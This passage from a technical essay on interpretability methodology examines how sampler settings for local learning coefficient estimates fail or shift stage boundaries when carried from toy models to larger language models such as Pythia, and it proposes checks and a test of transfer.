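before adding noise. The walk is stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the largest curvature it can tolerate is

μ = (4/ε − γ)/nβ

With the two-layer language model's ε of 0.001 and the Gemma model's γ of 50,000, the factor would be −24 even where the loss is flat, so the pull toward the checkpoint alone would make the walk diverge.

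A step size tuned on part of a model can also fail on the whole model. Varying all the weights includes every direction available when only one attention head varies, so adding weights can raise the largest curvature but never lower it. Ji and colleagues saw this in the Pythia model with a billion parameters. With ε = 0.0001 and nβ = 636, which put the limit on curvature at about 63, chains diverged when they varied the whole model or one of its MLPs (the block in each layer that processes every position separately). If the loss sharpens during training, the curvature can also pass the limit for a fixed step size.

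Choosing a tiny ε to be safe helps only if the chain is lengthened in proportion. Otherwise the walk travels less far, and that alone changes the estimate.

### Why a fixed localization strength fails

At γ = 300, an unconstrained weight spreads by 0.058. How much this disturbs the network depends on the size of its weights, which are usually smaller in wider networks. A layer sums many weighted inputs, and its designers keep the sum at a reasonable size by starting the weights at roughly one over the square root of the width. The Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters have a width of 2,048, which gives starting weights of roughly 0.022. The allowed spread is therefore 2.6 times a typical starting weight.

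The ratio matters because random changes to the weights add up the same way as the weights' own random-looking contributions. If every weight in a layer moves by 2.6 times its typical size, the noise in the layer's output is about 2.6 times as large as the signal. In the smallest Pythia model, which has a width of 128, the typical weight is 0.088, so the same γ allows a spread of only 0.65 typical weights. Keeping the ratio at 0.65 for a width of 2,048 would require a γ of 4,800. By this argument, γ should grow in proportion to the width, but Gordon and colleagues used 300 throughout.

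The loss can constrain the weights more tightly than γ does only in steep directions. With γ = 300 and nβ = 10, the loss matches the pull from γ only where the curvature reaches 30. Most directions in a large network are likely to be much flatter than that. Moving along hundreds of millions of them at once can ruin the model, even though moving along any one may do almost no harm.

The Gemma settings are much tighter. A γ of 50,000 allows a spread of 0.0045, about a fifth of a typical weight of 0.022. These settings may therefore leave the model's behaviour largely intact, although comparing the spread with one typical weight can't establish that. Wang, Donoway and Murfet caution that they have little theoretical control over how closely their samples follow the intended distribution.

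### A bracket circuit in a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these settings on a large model, measuring all 154 public checkpoints of the billion-parameter Pythia model. They wanted to know whether the geometry of the loss changes when the model's mechanisms do. Testing this requires identifying a mechanism without using geometry.

The chosen task was bracket matching, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, as in ( [ ] ). The model learns this only partly. At the end of training, when a closing bracket comes next, the model's top prediction is the correct one in 59.5 per cent of cases. It misses the rest mainly because it often predicts another opening bracket, which is usually legal too. When only the four types of closing bracket are compared, it ranks the correct one first in 86 per cent of cases.

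To find the circuit, the team removed the output of each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs), measured how much worse the predictions became, and traced which components passed information to which. This gave a circuit of 26 components in five stages, from reading the brackets to writing the answer. As a check, they deleted the part of the internal signal that encodes which brackets are open. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, whereas deleting random parts of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

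They then ran plain SGLD on every component, every layer and the whole model at every checkpoint. They calibrated the settings on single heads at the step 2,000 checkpoint and scaled them by hand for anything larger. For the whole model, they divided the single-head ε by five and multiplied γ by eight. Some of this scaling had no effect. Over the 160 steps of a head's chain, γ's pull towards the starting weights reduced the head's displacement by only about 0.002 per cent, so how far the weights moved depended on the noise and the chain length.

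In a follow-up on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, the weights ended a median of 4.76 times their typical size away from where they started. At the last checkpoint, the whole model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 nats to an average of 10.56. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,304 tokens would have a loss of 10.83, so the draws described a network that had lost nearly everything it had learned.

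### When the LLC curve copies the loss curve

With settings this loose, the draws may leave the model performing about equally badly at every checkpoint, so their average loss hardly changes. The estimate is this average minus the checkpoint's own loss, which makes it roughly a constant minus the ordinary loss. Its curve is then the loss curve turned upside down, and a plateau rule for detecting stages would find the plateaus of the loss.

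That is largely what happened with the whole-model estimates. Across the 154 checkpoints, their correlation with the negative of the loss was 0.99 on both the two-bracket and four-bracket versions of the task. Assuming a constant loss for the draws explained 86 and 92 per cent of the variation, respectively. From step 2,000 onwards it explained only 18 and 49 per cent, so the later part of the curve did reflect something besides the loss, but the large early changes mostly reflected changes in the loss.

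The estimates for single components tracked overall trends better than the timing of changes. The team trained a simple readout on the model's internal state to recover the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Over the whole of training, the estimates had a median rank correlation of 0.75 with the readout's accuracy, but for changes from one checkpoint to the next, the correlation was 0.05. A stage detector needs agreement between checkpoints, since two quantities that both grow during training can easily correlate over the whole run.

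The chains were also too short. In 90.5 per cent of the component estimates the team could check, the loss was still rising during the last 60 draws. Using only those draws instead of the whole chain nearly doubled the typical estimate but barely changed the ranking of the components.

More usual settings did not solve the problem. The team repeated the follow-up with γ = 100, nβ of 636 or 1,700, and a step size ε of 0.00001 or 0.0001. The weights still moved by a median of 3.0 or 6.9 times their typical size, depending on ε, and no chain ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions. Most estimates were now negative, with medians of −172 and −544 at the smaller step size. The stronger gradient trained the model on brackets while the noise scattered its weights. At the final checkpoint, with the smaller step size and nβ = 636, the whole model's loss on brackets fell from 1.38 to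 0.81. The loss could fall because Pythia's training had not minimised the loss on brackets alone.

Tightening γ did preserve the predictions, but keeping each weight within about 0.05 of its typical size takes a γ of roughly 700,000. At that strength, the gradient of the loss has almost no influence on where the draws fall. The draws are random noise around the checkpoint, so the estimate depends on the sum of the curvatures and no longer measures the number of constrained directions.

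Raising nβ to match would, at least in principle, restore the influence of the loss. Ji and colleagues tried this on seven components at six checkpoints, using a variant of MALA, which rejects some moves. At the highest values of nβ, many of the chains failed their convergence checks because steep directions required small steps, which moved too slowly along flat ones. No value of γ alone solves this, so at this scale the draws either fail to preserve the model's behaviour or barely respond to the loss.

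### Draws that keep the predictions intact

Ji and colleagues therefore stopped relying on the pull to keep the draws close and instead defined the permitted region by the model's behavior. A draw counted only if the model's predictions differed from the checkpoint's by at most 0.02 nats on average, its loss by at most 0.1 nats and its accuracy by at most two percentage points. These limits had to hold at the draw's full distance from the checkpoint and at a half and a quarter of that distance. In addition, no group of weights could move by more than half its typical size.

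They drew random displacements for one component at a time and checked each against these conditions. With a spread of 0.025 times the size of a typical weight, every draw passed in 99.96 per cent of component-checkpoint combinations. This fell to 88.5 per cent with a spread of 0.1, and to 52 per cent with 0.2. A researcher can use the same check on any model to see whether borrowed settings are still local. The check compares predictions before and after each draw and doesn't require a known LLC.

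Staying local also means that the LLC estimate adds little to what the curvatures already show. Inside the permitted region, a quadratic approximation of the loss was off by only 0.04 per cent at a spread of 0.025. Flatter directions such as w⁴ set the LLC apart from ordinary curvature, but they contribute almost nothing at this distance. The team therefore computed the curvatures directly, without a random walk, for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints.

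### Weights that grow during training

Weights change size as a network trains, so a localization setting that suits one checkpoint may not suit another in the same run. A constant γ allows the same absolute spread at every checkpoint. For the MNIST classifiers, Cai instead adjusted γ to keep the spread the same relative to the current weights. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can put a trough at different steps.

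Ji and colleagues computed half the sum of the curvatures in two ways, measuring displacements in units of the final weights and in units of the weights at each checkpoint. The first way corresponds to a constant γ. The table gives three of their components at the six checkpoints for which they list values.

| Component | Units | Step 0 | 512 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
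| Head in first layer | Final weights | 0.167 | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Head in first layer | Current weights | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.054 |
| MLP in third layer | Final weights | 2.801 | 1.395 | 0.344 | 0.204 | 0.243 | 0.506 |
| MLP in third layer | Current weights | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.123 | 0.345 | 0.506 |
| Head in eighth layer | Final weights | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
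| Head in eighth layer | Current weights | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.050 |

When distance is measured in units of the final weights, all three curves reach their lowest listed value at step 8,000. In units of the current weights, the first curve reaches its lowest listed value at step 512 and the second at step 2,000, while the third rises throughout and has no trough. The model, inputs and checkpoints are identical, so the change of unit alone moved or erased the boundary.

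Both choices are valid. A constant γ shows how the loss responds to a fixed change in the weights, and a relative γ shows how it responds to a fixed percentage change. Ji and colleagues preferred fixed units because a displacement then means the same change at every checkpoint. But a toy model whose weights barely grow would give nearly the same curve either way. A researcher could tune a detector on it without noticing the choice, which could then move a boundary by thousands of steps in a model whose weights grow a lot.

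### How well curvature follows the mechanism

When predictions were preserved, the geometry followed the mechanism to some extent. For each component, Ji and colleagues compared changes in the sum of its curvatures between checkpoints with changes in how much removing it affected the predictions. After they controlled for loss, weight size and training step, the median rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 per cent of the components. They found much the same for a subset of 33 components on a fresh batch of bracket strings.

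Most of that agreement reflects a trend that the whole model shares. The correlation was 0.50 when a component's own removal effect was replaced with the median effect across all components, and 0.26 when it was replaced with the effect of another component chosen at random. The sum of the curvatures is therefore a reasonable indicator of when the whole model is changing, but a poor indicator of which part is changing.

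A count of the constrained directions was more specific. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own removal effect and 0.13 with the median effect. However, the correlation with a component's own effect was much stronger outside the circuit, at 0.47 for the 118 other components and 0.09 for the 26 in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which raises the sum but not the count. If this holds elsewhere, a detector set to count directions could miss the growth of a circuit that has already formed.

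These correlations come from curvatures computed directly, so they don't show that SGLD is reliable at this scale. The team didn't derive stage boundaries. A median correlation of 0.51 between successive changes makes it plausible that some boundaries in the two curves would fall close together, but it doesn't measure how close.

### The same model on other data

The agreement was weaker for brackets in natural text and code. At the final checkpoint, a carefully sampled LLC estimate ranked the components much as removing them did on the artificial strings, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural contexts the correlation was 0.16, and slightly negative among attention heads alone. The natural set had only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial set, and the team had identified the circuit only on artificial strings.

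The localization convention accounts for much of the disagreement between geometry and mechanism on real data. The spread was originally a tenth of the typical weight in each group of weights. Giving every weight the same absolute spread of 0.001 instead raised the correlations to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural contexts. This changed both the size of the disturbance and its distribution over the weights, so it isn't clear which of the two helped. The original setting had looked adequate on the artificial task, where the correlation was 0.64, but the choice of setting mattered much more on natural data.

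### One set of settings for many training runs

When settings are carried between runs of the same network, the data changes but the size does not. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* does this with regression transformers. Each network trains on either a fixed number of linear rules, from one to 32,768, or an unlimited supply. The paper calls this number the task diversity. With few rules, a network ends up memorising them, and with many it learns a general method that also works for new rules. With an intermediate number, it first approaches the general method and later shifts to memorisation.

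The team tuned the sampler on a small subset of runs and checkpoints. They tried a grid of values for ε and nβ and looked for a range in which the estimate no longer depended on ε. They chose the largest nβ in that range, to get as close as possible to the theoretical value, and then the largest ε, to keep the chains short. They used these settings for every run.

In this study, testing whether the estimate depends on ε also tests whether it depends on the effective localization. The pull was too weak to limit the spread of the weights in flat directions, so changing ε in the sweep changed the effective localization too. Where the estimate stayed level across values of ε, it was insensitive to both. But the sweeps used 1,500 steps per chain and the final estimates used 4,000, so weights in flat directions could spread about 1.6 times as far in the final runs as in the runs used to justify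 the settings.

The settings suited some runs better than others. At 25 checkpoints, the team compared the average loss at the start and end of the retained part of each chain. The two values differed by less than 1 per cent at 16 checkpoints and by less than 2 per cent at 22. The largest differences were at the final checkpoints of runs with few rules, where the chains had not settled. The team calls the settings a compromise, chosen so that the runs could be compared fairly.

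Using one setting for every run doesn't by itself make a comparison fair, because the error can differ between runs. The LLC was expected to rise with the number of rules a network had memorised, and the estimates did rise. The chains that hadn't settled were at the low end of this range. If their loss was still rising, their estimates were too low, which would exaggerate the trend. Differences of a few per cent can't produce the whole trend, so the conclusion probably holds. But they could shift the number of rules at which the two kinds of solution have equal LLCs, and the explanation of when networks switch depends on that comparison.

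### Transitions that really do move

The same experiment shows how much a real transition can move when only the data change. For each run, the team recorded the step at which the loss on new rules was lowest, which is roughly when the network is closest to the general method. This measure does not use a sampler, and all the networks started from the same weights.

| Number of rules in training | Step with lowest loss on new rules |
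|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 46 | 3,300 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |
| 4,096 | 150,000 (end of training) |

The turning point comes more than eleven times later with 256 rules than with 16. A smoothing window or minimum stage length that suits the 16-rule run could be much too short for the 256-rule run. The jump between 46 and 64 rules may be less dramatic than it looks, since a small difference can move the lowest point of a shallow curve a long way.

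The last row differs because the network with 4,096 rules never abandons the general method, so its loss on new rules is lowest at the final checkpoint. A detector that reports the lowest point of a curve returns a step for every run, including runs with no turning point. A researcher who developed this detector on networks with 16 to 128 rules could not have discovered the problem during tuning, because all of those networks have a turning point.

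Random seeds can have a similar effect. A 2026 forum study of the toy model of superposition, the small autoencoder that Chen and colleagues used, found clean jumps in about a quarter of 20 seeds. With so few seeds, the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent. Tuning a threshold only on seeds with clean jumps would leave out the harder cases. The study also found about three times more LLC drift in a regime without the transition, so a change in the LLC is not enough to show that a transition took place.

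The training procedure can also change the delay between a signal and the event it is meant to predict. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. A 2026 study found that a curvature signal's lead over this transition grew from 24 per cent of training to 95 per cent as the learning rate fell. Someone who measured the lead at the highest learning rate would expect the transition much too early at the lowest. Changing the sampler settings could not correct this error, because the delay itself changes with the learning rate.

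### Telling a bad setting from a real difference

When a boundary moves or disappears on a new model, the draws are the first thing to check, because bad settings usually leave signs in them. The weights may have moved by more than their typical size, the loss may still be rising at the end of the chain, or the draws may predict no better than chance. Plotting the estimate against the negative of the loss takes no extra sampling and would have revealed the problem with the whole-model curves of Ji and colleagues. These checks have to cover several points in training, since settings that work at step 2,000 may fail at step 100,000.

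Even when the draws are clean, the sampler can measure something different on the new model. A comparison is hard to interpret if the model and the settings change together. Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by how the model responded to them and found 510 groups in the smallest Pythia model but only 241 to 358 in the larger ones. They suggest that larger models might respond to more patterns at once, which would blur the groups, and that sampling gets harder and distances noisier in more dimensions. But nβ also changed, from 3 for the model with 160 million parameters to 10 for the one with 410 million. Running the 160-million model at both values would show how much of any difference between these two models comes from nβ.

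They also took the groups from the smallest model and checked whether the same tokens lay close together in the responses of each larger model. In every model up to 1.4 billion parameters, these tokens were much closer together than random sets of tokens. The smaller number of groups found in larger models therefore doesn't mean that the patterns are missing. A stage detector could be checked in a similar way, by taking a boundary found in a small model and looking for a change in the same behaviour in the large one, instead of counting boundaries in both.

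A measurement that doesn't use a sampler can then help show whether the difference is real. If the loss on new rules turns at step 3,000 in one run and at step 15,000 in another, and the LLC boundary moves with it, the difference is almost certainly real. If the behaviour changes at the same step in both runs but the boundary moves, the settings are the most likely cause. Another possibility is that the network reorganised its weights without changing what it does on the inputs tested, as the maze agent did when the cheese was in the corner. Repeating the measurement at the same spread relative to the weights, and with the same nβ/γ, would show whether the difference remains. Few researchers have enough compute to do this at every checkpoint of a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, but a handful of checkpoints on either side of the disputed boundary may be enough.

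## Tuning without fitting the detector to the expected answer

To retune a detector on a new model, researchers need a way to tell which settings are good. On a testbed, they can look for a range where the estimate doesn't change with the setting, compare the estimate with a known coefficient, or check whether the boundary falls where they expect a transition. The boundary check is the easiest to pass by luck, though it is tempting because a stage detector is meant to time transitions.

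### Flat regions and known coefficients

A step-size sweep estimates the LLC of one checkpoint at many step sizes. A flat stretch between the steps that are too small and those that overshoot suggests that neither error is large there. The *devinterp* package, from the research group Timaeus, runs the estimator on a grid of step sizes and inverse temperatures, eight of each by default. It can also draw a known coefficient as a horizontal plane through the results, so a researcher can see whether the flat region matches the known value.

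Some settings have no range over which the estimate stays flat. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* estimated the LLC of one trained network repeatedly, changing only the sampler, and found a log-linear relationship between the estimate and the localization strength γ, so the choice of γ is a matter of convention. Flatness can also be misleading. Cai's estimates levelled off at weak localization because the chains were too short for it to affect them. Cai varied one setting at a time from a fixed baseline, which isolates each effect but can't show that weaker localization needs a longer chain.

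Checks for flatness or agreement with a known coefficient don't test timing directly. A strong γ can fail both checks and still leave every peak in place. Two settings whose estimates differ by only 2 per cent can also put a broad peak at very different steps. A sweep should therefore also plot the boundary's position against the setting, which doesn't require knowing the correct position.

### Choosing the setting with the expected boundary

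Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on a testbed with a known transition time, and their timing errors are independent and spread evenly over ±1,000 steps. The absolute errors are then spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, and the smallest of n such errors averages

1,000/(n + 1)

With 20 settings, the winning setting's expected absolute error on the testbed is about 48 steps. If the errors don't carry over to a new run, that setting is no better there than any other, and its expected absolute error is 500 steps. Trying 100 settings would lower the error on the testbed to about 10 steps but leave the error on the new run at 500.

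Choosing a setting with low error on the testbed helps only modestly on a new run unless the settings' errors on the two runs are strongly correlated. If the errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ, a setting with almost no error on the testbed has a typical error on the new run of √(1 − ρ²) times that of a random setting. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical error by only 13 per cent, and one of 0.9 by 56 per cent. A researcher can't estimate this correlation from one testbed, but can do so by running all 20 settings on two.

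Choosing settings by their timing also weakens a later claim that the boundary coincides with a known event. In the example, each setting has a 10 per cent chance of placing the boundary within 100 steps of the transition, so there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 settings will do so. The 20 boundaries would span about 1,810 steps on average, which describes the uncertainty much better than the 48-step error of the best setting.

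*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses a sampler to measure how strongly one training example influences another at each checkpoint. The study narrowed the sampler's settings using known LLCs, then chose the ones for its main toy result by how well they correlated with a reference experiment, which removed one example and retrained the network. It then presented this correlation as confirmation, so the agreement is somewhat overstated. But the correlation changed smoothly across settings, and a formula that doesn't use a sampler gave similar curves, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

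For a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the study shows results from the settings that best identified tokens of the same type. It reports similar dynamics for the other settings tried, though these covered only two values of nβ (256 and 1,024) and two of γ (500 and 1,000).

### Calibrating from the chains

Hoogland and colleagues give a procedure that relies on the behaviour of the chains instead of the expected boundary. They rewrite the SGLD update, with its signs corrected here, as

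w ← w − β̃∇L(w) − γ̃(w − w*) + noise of variance ε

where β̃ = ε·nβ/2 and γ̃ = ε·γ/2. They then sweep a grid of β̃, γ̃ and ε at the final checkpoint.

A flat region along the ε axis of this grid is weaker evidence than it looks. For one weight with loss μw²/2 and no pull, the formula for overshooting becomes, in this notation,

λ̂ = 1/(2 − β̃μ)

The estimate no longer depends on the step size ε, so if β̃μ is 1, it is twice the correct value of 1/2 at every ε. The flat region would show that the loss is roughly quadratic over the distances the draws cover, but it wouldn't rule out overshooting. To test for overshooting, a researcher has to keep nβ and γ fixed, which means changing β̃ and γ̃ in proportion to ε.

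Hoogland and colleagues also plot the running estimate, which uses only the draws so far. After τ steps it is

λ̂(τ) = [ (τ − 1)·λ̂(τ − 1) + nβ( L(w at step τ) − L(w*) ) ] / τ

Plotting this for each chain, along with the average over chains, reveals three common failures:

- The estimate explodes because the gradient term is too large.
- It is still changing at the end of the chain because ε is too small.
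- It drops because a weak pull has let the chain escape to a better solution.

A running average reacts slowly to late problems. If a chain gives an estimate of 100 for 4,000 steps and then escapes to a region where the estimate would be 0, the running estimate after 5,000 steps is still 80. A plot of the raw loss would show the drop immediately.

The last step is to test the chosen settings on earlier checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings which behave well at the end of training can diverge earlier, when the loss has a more complex shape and the chains are less stable. A detector tuned only on a finished model could therefore fail around the first stage boundaries.

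A more recent procedure tunes on several checkpoints from the start. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) studied one transformer that models connected paths across a grid and another that predicts the motion of colliding particles. For each model, they swept the step size, nβ and γ at several checkpoints and inspected plots of the loss. They rejected settings if the loss had large spikes, didn't level off or was strongly autocorrelated, or if separate chains levelled off at different values. They extended the sweep until one setting worked at every selected checkpoint, adding steps or increasing the batch size if necessary. They then ran the sampler at every checkpoint and inspected the plots again.

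None of these criteria involves the timing of a transition, which protects the procedure from the selection bias described above. But they depend on visual judgement, and a chain can settle on a biased value. Hitchcock and colleagues leave open how robust the procedure is and how best to tune.

The software documentation contains similar warnings. In *DevInterp*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) called LLC estimation "more of an art than a science". In version 2.0, Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026) warn that all sampling is sensitive to its settings. This version returns an estimate for each chain and the loss at every step, so users can make these checks themselves. Its examples use a step size of 0.001 and nβ = 30, but these values are only a starting point for a new model.

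### Rules fixed before the main runs

Fixing the rules in advance keeps researchers from adjusting them to suit the result. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) studied small transformers learning addition modulo 97. Truong tested whether measurements of a checkpoint could identify one from another run that would respond similarly to a brief change in training. Truong developed the rule for selecting checkpoints on five pairs of pilot runs and fixed it before training ten new pairs.

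The rule included only checkpoints from before test accuracy first passed 0.95. Accuracy sometimes fell below 0.95 again long after a network had learned the task, so a rule based only on current accuracy would have counted those late checkpoints as early. Using the first crossing reclassified only 47 of the scan's roughly 6,000 rows, but a stage detector that used the last upward crossing could date the transition far too late in the affected runs.

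Truong calls a choice "preregistered" only if it was made before any data was seen, and "frozen" if it was made after the pilot runs but before the main ones. By this standard, detector settings tuned on a toy model and then left unchanged are frozen.

Truong's controls could also be adapted to stage detection. Fifteen measurements of weights, internal representations and gradients appeared to improve the matching of checkpoints by 16.1 per cent over loss and weight size alone. Truong then kept the part of each measurement that loss and weight size predicted and shuffled the rest between runs. In 30 of 100 shuffles the improvement was at least as large, so the gain is weak evidence that the measurements added anything. A similar control for a stage detector would compare each run's boundaries with the transition times of other runs. If the boundaries match those times as well as they match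 the run's own, the detector may only be detecting a schedule common to all runs.

To find out how strong a signal the test could detect, Truong added an artificial one to the measurements. The test detected it reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the corresponding signal in the real measurements, so the negative result doesn't rule out weaker effects. Adding peaks of known height to an LLC curve would similarly show which stages a detector could miss.

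Separate control runs are another safeguard, and Kakati used them to set alarm thresholds. Researchers can also report results for every acceptable setting instead of only the best one. Truong did this for a regression penalty and reported correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 across all five values tried. A stage-detection study could report the earliest and latest position of each boundary over all settings that pass the chain checks, along with the share of settings that miss it. It should also report the boundaries found over a range of changepoint penalties.

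### A test of transfer

The following test would show whether settings from a toy model work on a larger one:

1. Choose all the settings on the testbed and freeze them, including the boundary rule and the units of each setting.
2. Train a target model with several random seeds, and date its transition by a method that doesn't use the detector.
3. Apply the frozen settings to some of these runs and record the timing errors.
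4. Retune on the other runs by a written procedure, then apply the new settings to the runs from step 3.
5. Compare the two sets of errors, in steps and in transition widths, and count missing and extra boundaries.

Separate runs for retuning are essential, because otherwise the retuned settings benefit from the same selection bias as the best of the 20 settings.

Suppose that over ten runs the frozen settings place the boundary 600 steps late on average and the retuned settings 100 steps late. If the difference between them has a standard deviation of 400 steps across runs, its average of 500 has a standard error of about 126, so retuning clearly helps. But if the transition itself varies by 2,000 steps between seeds, the frozen settings may still be accurate enough to estimate when this kind of model usually changes, though they would not be accurate enough to identify the data a particular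 run was training on at its transition. If the errors are large with both settings, the statistic probably doesn't track that transition well.

The testbed needs known transition times, and the toy network in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* has them. It is a deep linear network that learns the features of eight living things, first separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. If a distinction has strength s in the data, the network's learned strength g follows

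g(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / [ e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀ ]

where g₀ is the starting strength and τ depends on the learning rate. Setting g to s/2 gives the midpoint of the transition, (τ/2s)·ln(s/g₀ − 1). The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes (τ/2s)·ln 81. With τ = 1,000 steps and g₀ = 0.0001, a distinction of strength 2 has its midpoint at about step 2,480 and a width of 1,100 steps. For strength 1, the midpoint is at about step 4,610 and the width is 2,200.

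The formula assumes small starting weights and a small learning rate. These transitions are gradual and arise from ordinary training, unlike a sudden freeze imposed by the experimenter. The study also confirmed the timing of an influence peak by removing the dog example for 100 epochs at a time, starting at points 200 epochs apart. The removal affected learning about cats most around epoch 6,000, where the sampled influence peaked.

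For the target, the reference could be when test accuracy first exceeds a threshold, or when a regression transformer's loss on new rules is lowest. Karlov and Kravatskiy used a fixed threshold on ResNet-18, which corresponds to step 3 of this test.

### The cost of retuning

Hoogland and colleagues needed about 125 hours on one A100 GPU to compute the LLC curve of the one-layer language model, compared with 200 for the two-layer model. Repeat runs of the two-layer model with fewer chains took about 2 hours each on a TPU, Google's AI chip. The regression transformer took up to 72 CPU-hours per training run.

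The two-layer curve covered about 500 checkpoints and took 0.4 GPU-hours for each. A sweep of 64 settings at five checkpoints would take 128 GPU-hours with all 20 chains, or about 26 with four. The smaller sweep would add 13 per cent to the compute needed for the curve. This percentage doesn't depend on model size if the numbers of settings, chains and checkpoints stay the same.

Hoogland and colleagues found that the absolute amount of compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, the same curve for a billion-parameter model would take around 60,000 GPU-hours, though that figure may be too high because small models often use a GPU inefficiently. Longer chains also require more compute. Hitchcock and colleagues used 12 chains of 10,240 steps per estimate for their grid model, about 31 times as many steps as the two-layer language model needed.

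Even on a large model, a study's design can matter more than the compute needed for tuning. Ji and colleagues made 49,588 estimates in their SGLD runs on the bracket task. Each estimate used two chains of 160 to 210 steps, for a total of about 16 million sampler steps. Sweeping 64 settings for the whole model at five checkpoints, with chains of the same length, would have added less than 1 per cent to that total. With chains ten times longer, the sweep would have added about 8 per cent.

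The range of published settings supports retuning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.003 down to 0.00001 in five experiments. Hitchcock and colleagues settled on nβ = 50 for one model and 1,385 for the other. However, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* requires constant settings when comparing LLC estimates, because different values of γ could produce different estimates for identical networks.

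These positions are compatible if researchers don't treat all the settings alike. The step size and chain length should affect only how well the sampler works, so researchers can retune them for every model. Changing nβ or γ changes what the estimate measures, so comparisons between models should keep both fixed, or scale them by a rule chosen in advance. If a model can't be sampled reliably at the shared values, its curve can still help date its own stages, but the curve's height can't be compared with those of other models.
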